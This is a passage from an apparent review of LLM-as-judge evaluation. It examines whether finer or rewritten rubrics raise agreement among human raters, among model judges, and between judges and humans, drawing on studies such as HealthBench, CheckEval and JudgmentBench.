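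They also tested what predicts disagreement. Which criterion was being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, and they conclude too strongly from this that better rubrics alone won't raise the limit on agreement. Whether two physicians disagree on one case is a yes/no outcome, which is hard to predict even when disagreement rates differ a lot between criteria. The average disagreement rate was 22.7%, so explaining 3.9% of the variance implies a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. Physicians would disagree on about 14% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation below the average, and on about 31% for one that far above it.

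The wording of the criteria had a small effect on agreement. Raters disagreed somewhat more often when more of a criterion called for a value judgment rather than a check of facts or procedure. A criterion's length made no clear difference. This is weak evidence about how to write a rubric, because there were only 34 criteria and the three language models used to classify their wording often gave different answers.

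Missing information had a clearer effect. For some HealthBench conversations, physicians agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty involved. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was an open medical question, but on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased something ambiguously. For example, two physicians might agree that the evidence for a treatment is mixed, but disagree about whether a response should recommend a dose before asking the patient's weight.

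The criteria may explain part of this difference, because they probably vary with the type of conversation. One HealthBench criterion, which Han and Kim quote, fails any response that asks the user for more information. It makes sense only when the user has already provided enough. Borgohain and Mariathas's comparison doesn't adjust for such differences in criteria, so missing information may matter less than it appears to.

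Borgohain and Mariathas recommend filling in the information missing from the conversations. That should make the verdicts more consistent, but real users often leave things out, and a benchmark should test how models respond when they do. The rubric's author could instead leave the user's message unchanged and state what a response should do about the missing detail.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no physician judged the same case twice. In a 1930 study that Jönsson and Balan describe, 61 teachers marked the same work twice, 11 weeks apart. On most assignments, only about a quarter of them gave the same mark both times. Without a similar test for physicians, we can't tell how much of their disagreement comes from stable differences of opinion and how much from each physician's own inconsistency.

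### Choosing the criteria

The raters in InFoBench and HealthBench worked from fixed criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen the same criteria themselves. Suppose an email asks for the repair, gives the date, proposes a time and closes politely, but is too long at 190 words. One rater's rubric covers the repair, the date and the length, so the email scores 2/3. Another's covers the repair, the date, the time and the closing, so it scores 4/4. The raters would agree on every verdict if they used the same list, but they give different scores because they chose different criteria. The graders of business questions, who each wrote their own rubric, also sometimes gave the same work very different scores.

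*Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024), an interview study of how examiners assess undergraduate theses, notes that shared criteria don't make grades consistent. The grades also depend on how examiners understand the rubric and what they think makes a good thesis. As its title suggests, two examiners can give the same grade for different reasons, and a statistic calculated only from the grades would count this as agreement.

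Raters may also resist a total that seems wrong to them. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, Moons and Vandervieren identify this mismatch between the scheme's grade and the marker's overall impression as a major source of variation in mathematics marking. They developed a method in which markers tick prepared feedback items, and compared a version that shows the resulting grade with one that hides it.

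The same could happen when people evaluate language models. A rater who thinks an email deserves to pass might be generous about the polite closing if the email needs one more point. Hiding the points and the total would make this harder. But a rater may disagree with the total because the rubric has missed something important, so evaluators who hide the total should still ask raters for an overall opinion afterward.

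## Whether model judges agree more with humans when rubrics are finer

FLASK's judge agreed more closely with people when it scored separate skills, and BiGGen Bench's judges agreed most closely when the criteria were written for each prompt. In later experiments, prompt-specific criteria helped judges choose between medical answers, but scoring essays trait by trait made little difference, and in one test with current judges, a longer checklist lowered agreement with people.

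### Four levels of rubric for medical answers

Dhole compared four levels of rubric detail on HealthBench conversations: no rubric, the five general axes, the 37 shared criteria, and the physicians' criteria for the specific conversation. Judges from the Qwen family of open models each scored two answers to the same conversation, one by a physician and one meant to be worse. The judge gave a single score when it had no rubric; otherwise it checked one criterion per call, and a program added up the points.

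The judges preferred the physician's answer most often with the prompt-specific criteria. They also preferred it more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Coarse criteria often led to ties, because the judges marked both answers as meeting them. Similarly, a courteous email about a refund and a courteous email about the leaking tap would both pass "Does it communicate well?", but only the second would pass "Asks the landlord to fix the leaking tap".

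The way Dhole produced the worse answers favors the prompt-specific criteria, though. A Qwen model wrote these answers after reading the conversation, but it had to follow criteria written for other, randomly chosen conversations. The resulting answer may be accurate and well organized, but it is likely to leave out what the user needed, which is what prompt-specific criteria check. The outcome could differ for an answer that covers everything but gets a dose wrong. A judge that had learned the right dose could catch this error without a rubric, whereas a judge using a rubric could miss it if no criterion mentioned the dose.

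Nobody rated the pairs either. Dhole assumed that the physician's answer was better, although physicians' answers earned an average of only 37% of the available points under the physicians' own criteria. The experiment is good evidence that specific criteria help a judge notice when an answer doesn't fit the question, but weaker evidence about whether they increase agreement with human ratings.

### Essays scored whole or trait by trait

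Huynh and colleagues used real human scores for essays by American school students. The essays came from three assignments in the ASAP dataset, where trained raters had given each essay one overall score. In a companion dataset, ASAP++, other people scored the same essays on four or five traits, such as organization and word choice. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored the essays both overall and by trait.

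The table shows Kendall's tau between judge and human scores when the judge saw three example essays and scored each trait in a separate call. The middle column averages the published figures for the separate traits.

| Judge and assignment | Judge's overall score, humans' overall score | Judge's trait scores, humans' trait scores | Judge's trait scores, humans' overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, assignment 1 | 0.387 | 0.535 | 0.401 |
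| GPT-4o, assignment 4 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o, assignment 6 | 0.644 | 0.620 | 0.644 |
| Llama, assignment 1 | 0.571 | 0.520 | 0.470 |
| Llama, assignment 4 | 0.699 | 0.668 | 0.707 |
| Llama, assignment 6 | 0.680 | 0.625 | 0.671 |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that analytic rubrics don't consistently beat holistic ones. The exception is GPT-4o on the first assignment, where tau rises from 0.387 with holistic scoring to 0.535 with analytic scoring. They suggest that analytic scoring helped there because the overall rubric was especially complicated, but Llama did worse with analytic scoring on the same rubric.

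The first two columns also compare the judge with different sets of human scores, produced by different people following different instructions. For the first assignment, the people giving overall scores had to ignore spelling and grammar, while one of the traits in ASAP++ covers them. Across the three assignments, the two sets of human scores correlated at only 0.59 to 0.68. If people rate one trait more consistently than overall quality, a judge will match them better on that trait without having improved.

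The last column avoids this by comparing the trait scores with the humans' overall scores. On the first assignment, GPT-4o's gain almost disappears and Llama's trait scores do clearly worse. Most of the other differences are tiny.

This comparison is biased against trait scoring. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. If an essay is much better on four traits but slightly worse on the fifth, neither essay counts as better, so many pairs remain undecided. The researchers chose this rule to avoid inventing trait weights, and describe the result as a lower bound. A sensible weighted total would probably have matched the overall scores more closely.

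### Yes/no questions and the effect of ties

For instruction following, Huynh and colleagues reused the InFoBench responses with the experts' overall scores and yes/no answers.

| What the judge did, without examples | Tau, GPT-4o | Tau, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Answered one question per call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Answered all the questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

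Overall scoring seems to win, but again the human scores differ. The first row uses the experts' overall scores and the other two use their yes/no answers. Tau also treats these two kinds of score differently because of ties. The version that Huynh and colleagues used is:

τ = (C − D) / √(S₁ · S₂)

C is the number of pairs that the two raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. S₁ is the number of pairs in which the first rater gave the two items different scores, and S₂ is the same count for the second rater.

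The judge's scores had few ties because Huynh and colleagues calculated them from probabilities. A 90% probability of "yes" became a score of 0.9, while people could only answer yes or no. Suppose people decide that eight of ten emails give the date, and the judge assigns each of those eight a higher probability than the other two. The judge correctly orders all 16 pairs of emails that people scored differently. But it also gives different scores to the emails in the other 29 pairs, which people tied, so tau is 16 / √(16 × 45), or 0.60. If the judge had answered yes or no and matched people's answer on every email, tau would be 1.

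If nine emails give the date and one doesn't, even a perfect ordering gets a tau of only 0.45. The experts' overall scores are averages of three ratings, so they have fewer ties and allow a higher tau. The gap between 0.536 and 0.464 could therefore appear even if the judge were equally good at both tasks.

Huynh and colleagues also compared the share of questions that the judge answered "yes" with the experts' overall scores. GPT-4o reached 0.474 with separate calls, still below the 0.536 for its overall score. They suggest that the share of "yes" answers does worse because it gives every question the same weight. It may also do worse because the questions leave out some qualities, such as truthfulness.

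The drop from 0.464 to 0.167 is harder to dismiss because both figures use the same human answers. When the judge answered all the questions together, its probabilities leaned heavily toward "yes", possibly because a model that has just written "yes" several times is likely to write it again. On the essays, the effect was smaller and depended on the judge. Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of 13 traits, while GPT-4o did significantly better on six and significantly worse on four.

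Newer judges seem less prone to this problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three current models were about equally accurate on yes/no criteria either way. But those models reason before answering, and the study counted correct verdicts instead of correlating probabilities. If a judge gives one email a 99% chance of meeting a criterion and another 97%, both verdicts are "yes" and may well be right, but tau still depends on which probability is higher.

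### Checklists for uncertain cases

A checklist may be useful only when a judge's results are inconsistent. Furuhashi and colleagues had eight judges evaluate each item ten times without a checklist, then used a checklist only where the ten results varied enough. GPT-4o wrote six kinds of checklist: a basic version, a version half as long, a version one and a half times as long, one that anticipated possible answers, one that it had revised, and one that followed the TICK instructions.

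The judges chose the better response in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, and scored 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5. With eight judges and six checklists, each task had 48 combinations. On the pairs, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 combinations. Chance alone would produce two or three, although the combinations aren't independent because they share the same pairs. On the 1-to-5 scores, selective use made no significant difference in any combination.

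The 20 successes came from four of the eight judges. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B benefited from all six checklists, Qwen2.5 7B from five and Qwen2.5 32B from three. The other four judges, including the larger Gemma 2 27B, showed no significant difference with any checklist. No kind of checklist was best for every judge.

The two tasks also differ in how clear the right answer is. People agreed on more than 90% of the LLMBar pairs, and the dataset, like RubricBench, includes pairs built to mislead judges. The InFoBench experts' overall scores were much less consistent. With 250 responses and inconsistent expert scores to compare against, a modest improvement in the judges would be hard to detect.

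The judges without checklists were also fairly strong. They wrote their reasons before each score, and Furuhashi and colleagues averaged ten scores. A judge that has already considered the requirements ten times has less to gain from a checklist.

A poor checklist can also make a judge agree less with humans. One InFoBench task is to name the programming language of a line of code. The generated checklist has an item on whether the response identifies the `printf` function as typical of C, and another on the syntax of the conditional statement. An answer that just says "C" is correct but fails both. Without the checklist, Qwen2.5 7B gave the response a 5, the same score as the experts, but using the checklist moved its score away from theirs.

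### Describing a criterion in more detail

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, varied only how much they told the judge about a criterion. The shortest prompt had the judge rate a response's quality from 1 to 5. The second named a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third also defined it and described every score. The researchers compared the judge's ratings with human ratings on 34 criteria from eight datasets. The table gives average Pearson correlations.

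| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Criterion and scores described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Most judges agreed more with human raters when told which criterion to score. This is unsurprising, since the humans had rated that criterion and not general quality. Skill scoring had the same advantage in FLASK's comparison.

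The full description is a better test of what a detailed rubric adds, because the second and third prompts are meant to match the same human ratings. Including it raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation by 0.001. The correlations for the two smallest models rose by more than 0.05, but Phi-3's fell.

The effect also varied by task. The descriptions raised the judges' average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories and from 0.262 to 0.318 on another. Criteria for stories include empathy and surprise, and a judge can't easily guess what a 3 for surprise means without a description. On FLASK's own data, the correlation barely changed (0.409 and 0.408).

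FLASK's judge agreed less with humans without the rubric, but it had reference answers and explained its scores. Murugadoss and colleagues' judges had no reference answers and weren't asked to explain their scores. Score descriptions may be more useful to a judge that has the right answer and must decide how much an error matters.

Finer rubrics can't help a model judge much with recognizing errors. A rubric that assigns wrong answers a 1 doesn't help if the judge mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one. For logical correctness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. The weaker judges kept giving high marks to wrong solutions.

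### Judging a response in pieces

Evaluators can also divide the response into shorter passages. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) copied reports by AI research agents and planted one error in each copy, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. The judge scored the original and the copy separately, and counted as correct only if it scored the original higher. The researchers gave it either the whole report or a short passage, and had it produce either one score or scores on several general dimensions, which they averaged.

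| Judge | Whole report, one score | Whole report, dimensions | Passage, one score | Passage, dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Both changes helped every judge on the reports. Wang and colleagues also tested the judges on records of the agents' reasoning. Judging one step at a time again helped every judge there, but the dimensions had mixed effects. They raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on whole records from 22.9% to 37.1%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single steps from 34.3% to 21.4%.

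All of these figures count a tie as a mistake. A judge that gave random scores and never tied would be right 50% of the time, so most of the judges in the table did worse than guessing. They probably gave many originals and copies the same score. Averaging several dimensions makes ties less likely, because a single score from 1 to 5 has five possible values, while the average of four such scores has 17. Some of the improvement could therefore come from breaking ties, even at random. Separate figures for ties and wrong choices would show how much.

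Showing the judge a short passage that contains the planted error also gives it help it wouldn't have in practice, because an evaluator with a real report doesn't know where to look. The judge would have to score every passage, and averaging the scores might hide a single low one.

Some errors are also easier to see in the whole response. The judges were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they saw all of it. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes another 2026 study of tasks that required a complete answer. Judges that applied a detailed rubric to the whole response did better than judges that checked criteria separately, possibly because splitting the task makes omissions harder to notice.

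### Longer checklists with current judges

Few tests of granularity use judges from late 2026. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is one. In it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged whether 160 responses from the RAGTruth dataset were faithful to their sources. People had marked the unsupported claims in these responses, and half the responses had none. The judge either gave a verdict without a rubric or answered 3, 6 or 10 general yes/no checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. A response had to meet every check to pass.

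| Rubric | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

Three checks barely changed accuracy, and ten lowered it by 16 points. On SummEdits, a second dataset of summaries, ten checks lowered accuracy by only about three points.

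The checks were stricter than the annotators' labels. One check prohibited conclusions that the source did not directly support, and more than half of the 40 question-answering responses that annotators had labeled faithful failed it. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, which the annotators had accepted.

The rule for combining the checklist verdicts, under which a single "no" failed the response, did at least as much damage. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses, apparently because it could overlook one doubtful inference when judging the response as a whole.

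Asgari and colleagues also tested prompt-specific checks on reports about security weaknesses in simulated computer systems. With six checks written by a person, 95.8% of the correct reports passed, compared with 4.2% with twelve checks written by Claude Opus. Every flawed report failed under both lists. The model's checks often required something the task hadn't, such as advice on how to fix the weakness. The results were nearly the same with three different Claude judges, so a better judge wouldn't have solved the problem. But the human author had an advantage, because the checks targeted weaknesses the researchers had planted.

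### Why the results differ

| Test | Judges | Who wrote the criteria | Standard | Effect of finer criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhole, medical answers | Open Qwen models | Physicians | The physician's answer counts as better | Clear improvement |
| Huynh and colleagues, essays | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | Designers of the essay datasets | Human essay scores | Little difference in most cases |
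| Huynh and colleagues, instructions | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | Subject experts | Three experts' scores | Somewhat lower with separate calls, far lower with one call |
| Furuhashi and colleagues, pairs | Eight models, from 7B to GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Human labels with over 90% agreement | Significant in 20 of 48 cases |
| Furuhashi and colleagues, scores | The same eight | GPT-4o | Three experts' scores | None significant |
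| Murugadoss and colleagues, eight datasets | GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models | Designers of the datasets | Human ratings of each criterion | Almost none for GPT-4 Turbo, mixed for others |
| Wang and colleagues, research agents | Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The researchers | Planted errors | Better on reports, mixed on reasoning |
| Asgari and colleagues, faithfulness | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Human labels | Worse with 6 or 10 checks |

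The criteria in these tests differ most in how much new information they give the judge. A physician's criterion may include a fact that a small model lacks or a need that it would miss, while a description of "coherence" adds little for a strong judge. The larger gain from describing unusual criteria for stories is also consistent with this explanation.

Prompt-specific criteria may therefore work partly because they contain the answer. *Thomson* (2026) derives criteria for each legal question from a reference answer. A judge that gave a single score correlated at 0.35 with four legal experts, and the derived criteria closed most of the remaining gap. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, for exam grading, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. A fair test of granularity would give every judge the same reference answer, including the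 judge with no rubric. FLASK did this when it compared overall and skill scores, and the rubric's advantage was small.

The effect of finer rubrics also depends on the task. In many LLMBar and RubricBench pairs, one response is worse because it misses a single requirement, so a judge whose checklist includes that requirement can pick the better response. When humans score responses from 1 to 5, a judge can answer every checklist item correctly and still produce a score that people wouldn't give.

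The choice of human raters can matter more than the rubric. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one model judge with two groups who had rated the same news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times as large didn't close the gap, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowdworkers' varied mainly with the news article. None of the tests that used correlations found a rubric effect as large as this gap of 0.51. If a study changes both the raters and the rubric, a modest difference in agreement can't be attributed to the rubric.

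Judge strength doesn't explain the pattern well. Murugadoss and colleagues found that their strongest judge gained almost nothing from detailed descriptions. But when judges scored passages from research reports, the dimensions helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 and 34 points, compared with about 8 points for the two Qwen models. A strong judge may need less help understanding a criterion but be better at applying it. Current judges could therefore benefit from expert criteria that add information they lack, although Asgari and colleagues' results are a reason to compare any long checklist with a single verdict first.

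## When model judges agree with each other but not with humans

Yes/no questions can make model judges agree much more with each other but only a little more with people. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects with 12 judges on two human-rated datasets, SummEval (news summaries) and Topical-Chat (chatbot replies).

CheckEval turns a broad quality, such as fluency, into yes/no questions. People divide the quality into parts, such as grammar and formatting, and write a few questions about them. GPT-4o then adds variations and more specific questions, and removes any that repeat another question or stray from the quality's definition. This leaves 20 to 35 questions for each quality, and a text's score is the share of "yes" answers. Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval, a widely used method in which the judge gives each quality a single score.

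| | One score per quality (G-Eval) | Yes/no questions (CheckEval) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval: alpha between judges | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| SummEval: Fleiss' kappa between judges | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| SummEval: average Spearman correlation with humans | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Topical-Chat: alpha between judges | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat: Fleiss' kappa between judges | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat: average Spearman correlation with humans | 0.48 | 0.55 |

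The alphas for G-Eval are probably too low. Lee and colleagues also converted G-Eval's scores to two categories, and alpha and kappa should nearly match on such data. But for three large judges on Topical-Chat, they report an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.57. Measured by kappa, agreement between judges rose by 0.29 on SummEval and 0.11 on Topical-Chat, less than the average gain of 0.45 in the paper's abstract.

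Even these gains may partly come from how CheckEval measured agreement. Its figures seem to compare answers to individual questions, so some of the agreement may only reflect which questions usually get a "yes", as with the physicians' verdicts on HealthBench. Converting G-Eval's scores to two categories doesn't remove this advantage for CheckEval.

The strongest judges agreed with each other much more with CheckEval than with G-Eval, but only slightly more with people. On SummEval, kappa among the three judges that best matched people was 0.23 with G-Eval and 0.65 with CheckEval, although the three weren't quite the same models each time. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.55 for Mistral Large and from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the average improvement came from judges that had done badly with G-Eval, such as Mistral Small, which went from 0.18 to 0.45.

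Lee and colleagues found a likely reason for some of the remaining disagreement with people. SummEval defines fluency as the absence of formatting problems, capitalization errors and ungrammatical sentences, but its human raters often judged overall readability instead. On poor summaries, CheckEval's fluency scores matched the human scores less well than G-Eval's did. Judges that faithfully apply the written definition will agree with each other but differ from raters who used another one.

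Another test fits this explanation. Three people scored 20 summaries using the same checklists as the judges, and their scores correlated with those of three large judges at 0.72 to 0.73. The same judges' scores correlated with the original human scores on the whole dataset at only 0.46 to 0.55. The 20 summaries varied widely in quality, which makes high correlations easier to get, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the shared checklists.

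### How a clearer criterion can be wrong

Suppose five judges check emails to a landlord against the criterion "The email is polite". Three judges pass any email that isn't rude, and two also expect a thank-you. The email "Please could you fix the tap this week?" passes by three votes to two, and most people would agree with the majority.

An editor notices the split and rewrites the criterion as "The email thanks the landlord". All five judges now fail the email, so they agree perfectly, but they are all wrong by the standard people had in mind. If the editor had written "The email is not rude", the judges would have agreed more both with each other and with people. The editor can tell from the judges' disagreement that the criterion is ambiguous, but not which reading people intended.

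### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim tested this kind of editing in October 2026. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges scored 400 SummEval summaries, 1,000 HealthBench cases and 360 chatbot replies from USR, a set of human ratings of Topical-Chat conversations. The experiment used 129,770 requests, and the main evaluation cost about $237.

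Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the editor. It first split the SummEval and USR guidelines into short clauses. Together with HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which were left unchanged, this gave 75 clauses. On a fifth of the data, each judge marked every clause as pass, fail or not applicable. Han and Kim then ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed, and selected up to five for each quality, but no more than half of that quality's clauses. The editor received the cases on which the judges disagreed, along with the judges' reasons, and rewrote each selected clause once. If the judges had unanimously passed some cases and unanimously failed others on a clause, the new version also included examples. Han and Kim used human ratings only in the final comparison.

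Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control in which the same editor rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from those the procedure hadn't selected. This matched the number of selected clauses that were rewritten. Before the evaluation, they decided to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Alpha between judges, compared with the original rubric | Alpha between judges, compared with the control | Agreement with humans, compared with the original rubric |
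|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while alpha was 0.572 with the control. The gain therefore depended on finding the disputed clauses, not just on adding wording or examples. Agreement with the experts, which Han and Kim measured with Kendall's tau, fell from 0.501 to 0.494.

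Neither of the other datasets showed an effect that met the preset criteria. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench was not statistically significant after adjusting for the nine comparisons in the table. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases. Even an improvement as large as SummEval's on those cases would have raised the overall alpha by only about 0.01. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities.

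The control produced slightly higher agreement with humans than the targeted edits did on all three datasets. On SummEval, its tau was 0.516, which was 0.022 higher than that of the targeted edits. The intervals for all three differences include zero, so this may be chance, but the results don't support the hope that reducing disagreement between judges also increases their agreement with humans.

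Han and Kim measured agreement with humans using the five judges' average score, which could hide a small improvement in the individual judges. Averaging cancels some of each judge's errors, but it cancels less when the judges agree more. If the average matches people as well as before even though the judges have become more alike, each judge has probably improved a little, so someone who uses a single judge might benefit from the edits.

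On SummEval, average kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges and from 0.578 to 0.654 among the three small judges from different companies. Claude Haiku belongs to both groups. The editor is also a Claude model, so the new wording may have suited the Claude judges especially well, but that can't explain the whole result because agreement also rose in the mixed group.

In a preliminary check, Han and Kim tested two model judges on a HealthBench criterion that fails any response asking the user for more information. They wrote a response containing only follow-up questions, and Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna both wrongly marked the criterion as met. In its explanation, Claude Haiku correctly noted that the response failed the requirement, but it took "met" to mean that the failure had occurred. GPT-6 Luna gave no explanation, so it may have made the mistake for a different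 reason.

### A consensus that people don't share

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, released in June 2026, compared all three kinds of agreement on the same material. Five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. They scored three qualities. "Task quality" covered requirements that a rater could verify, while the study classed linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented information) as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between pairs.

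| Quality | Judge and judge | Human and human | Judge and human | Judge–human agreement as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The first column alone does not show this gap.

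Comparing individual raters throughout matters because an average contains less random error and is therefore easier to agree with. Had the researchers compared each judge with the average of the three humans, the task quality figure would have been 0.519, and the judges would have seemed to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

Random error lowers all the correlations in the table. A standard correction divides the judge–human correlation by the geometric mean of the other two correlations. The result is 1 if judges and people have the same idea of quality and differ only by random error. It is 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability. Much of what the judges agree on therefore differs from what people agree on, especially for linguistic acceptability.

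Adding judges helps only up to a point because they share errors, which also limit the benefit of longer rubrics. The correlations given here are cosines of the angles the study reports. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two human raters. The average of five judges reached 0.38, while the remaining human rater reached 0.43. By extrapolation, the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. On task quality, two judges were enough to exceed the human rater's correlation (0.57 versus 0.55).

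The contrast between verifiable and subjective qualities is less well supported, because it rests on only one verifiable quality. Whether an answer invents information is also largely a question of fact, so the judges may have done poorly on it because they lacked the necessary knowledge. On that quality, five judges together came close to the human rater (0.41 to 0.44). Results also varied by language, with agreement between judges exceeding judge–human agreement by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

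### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Judges could also agree because they react to the wording of a criterion and pay too little attention to the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which graded answers from four models against HealthBench's criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer.

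On criteria that weren't in its training data, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Verdicts on ResearchRubrics could also be predicted better than chance.

One innocent explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every email to the landlord asks for the repair, but few propose a time for it, so someone who had seen only the rubric could predict most of the verdicts, even if the judge had read every email and made no mistakes. Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench also depend partly on the criterion. It would help to know whether a classifier predicts human verdicts equally well from the same text, but Bagaria and colleagues didn't test this.

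They acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association, and ran two more experiments to address this. In one, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote an answer that met a criterion and an answer that violated it. Over 493 such pairs, the judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one 37.7% of the time, and did the reverse 17.8% of the time. In the remaining pairs it gave both answers the same verdict. Random verdicts would be right about both answers in 25% of pairs, so the judge's verdicts depended partly on the answers, but only 60% of its individual verdicts were correct.

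In the other experiment, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked both versions of the criterion as unmet. This can be correct. For example, a plain request for a repair meets neither "Thanks the landlord" nor its reversal, "Insults the landlord". The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a change in meaning doesn't guarantee that an answer will meet exactly one version.

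These experiments are good evidence that one small judge often misses changes that should affect its verdict, but weak evidence about current judges. Because they tested only one judge, they can't measure agreement between judges. They do suggest another way consensus can mislead, because two judges that mostly react to a criterion's wording will give matching verdicts whatever the response contains.

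### Dropping disputed criteria

Evaluators can also remove the criteria that judges dispute instead of rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* gives each criterion a score based on how often all the judges agree about it:

(1 + number of responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of responses)

The strictest version keeps a criterion only if this score is at least 0.80. If the judges all agree about whether the date is present in 17 of 20 emails, the score is 18/22, or 0.82, and the criterion stays. If they all agree about politeness in only 12 of 20, the score is 14/22, or 0.64, and the criterion is dropped. The judges' majority verdict then decides each remaining criterion.

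On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with verdicts from lawyers, this raised kappa between the judges' majority and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. A looser cut-off of 0.50 gave a kappa of 0.661. Unlike in Han and Kim's experiment, the judges' disagreements helped bring the results closer to the human labels.

It is hard to tell how much they helped. The paper doesn't report how many JudgmentBench criteria survived, although the filter removed more than half on two sets of financial tasks. On JudgmentBench, a criterion's score was also only weakly correlated with its agreement with humans (0.127). The filter is supposed to work without human labels, but the paper elsewhere describes the JudgmentBench panel as a mixture of humans and models. If human verdicts also influenced which criteria survived, some of the improvement came from selecting criteria that already matched those verdicts.

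The judges remained more lenient than the lawyers, giving positive verdicts 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the human labels. The method needs at least three judges to provide a useful signal, and it brought no additional gain on HealthBench, where there were only two.

Matching the lawyers' rubric scores is a limited test of a model judge's validity. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers either scored the answers with expert-written rubrics or chose the better answer in each pair. For each task, the researchers compared the order of the three levels that each method produced with the intended order. The average Spearman correlation was 0.908 for the lawyers' choices between pairs but only 0.150 for their rubric scores, so a judge that reproduced those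 scores perfectly would also have averaged 0.150.

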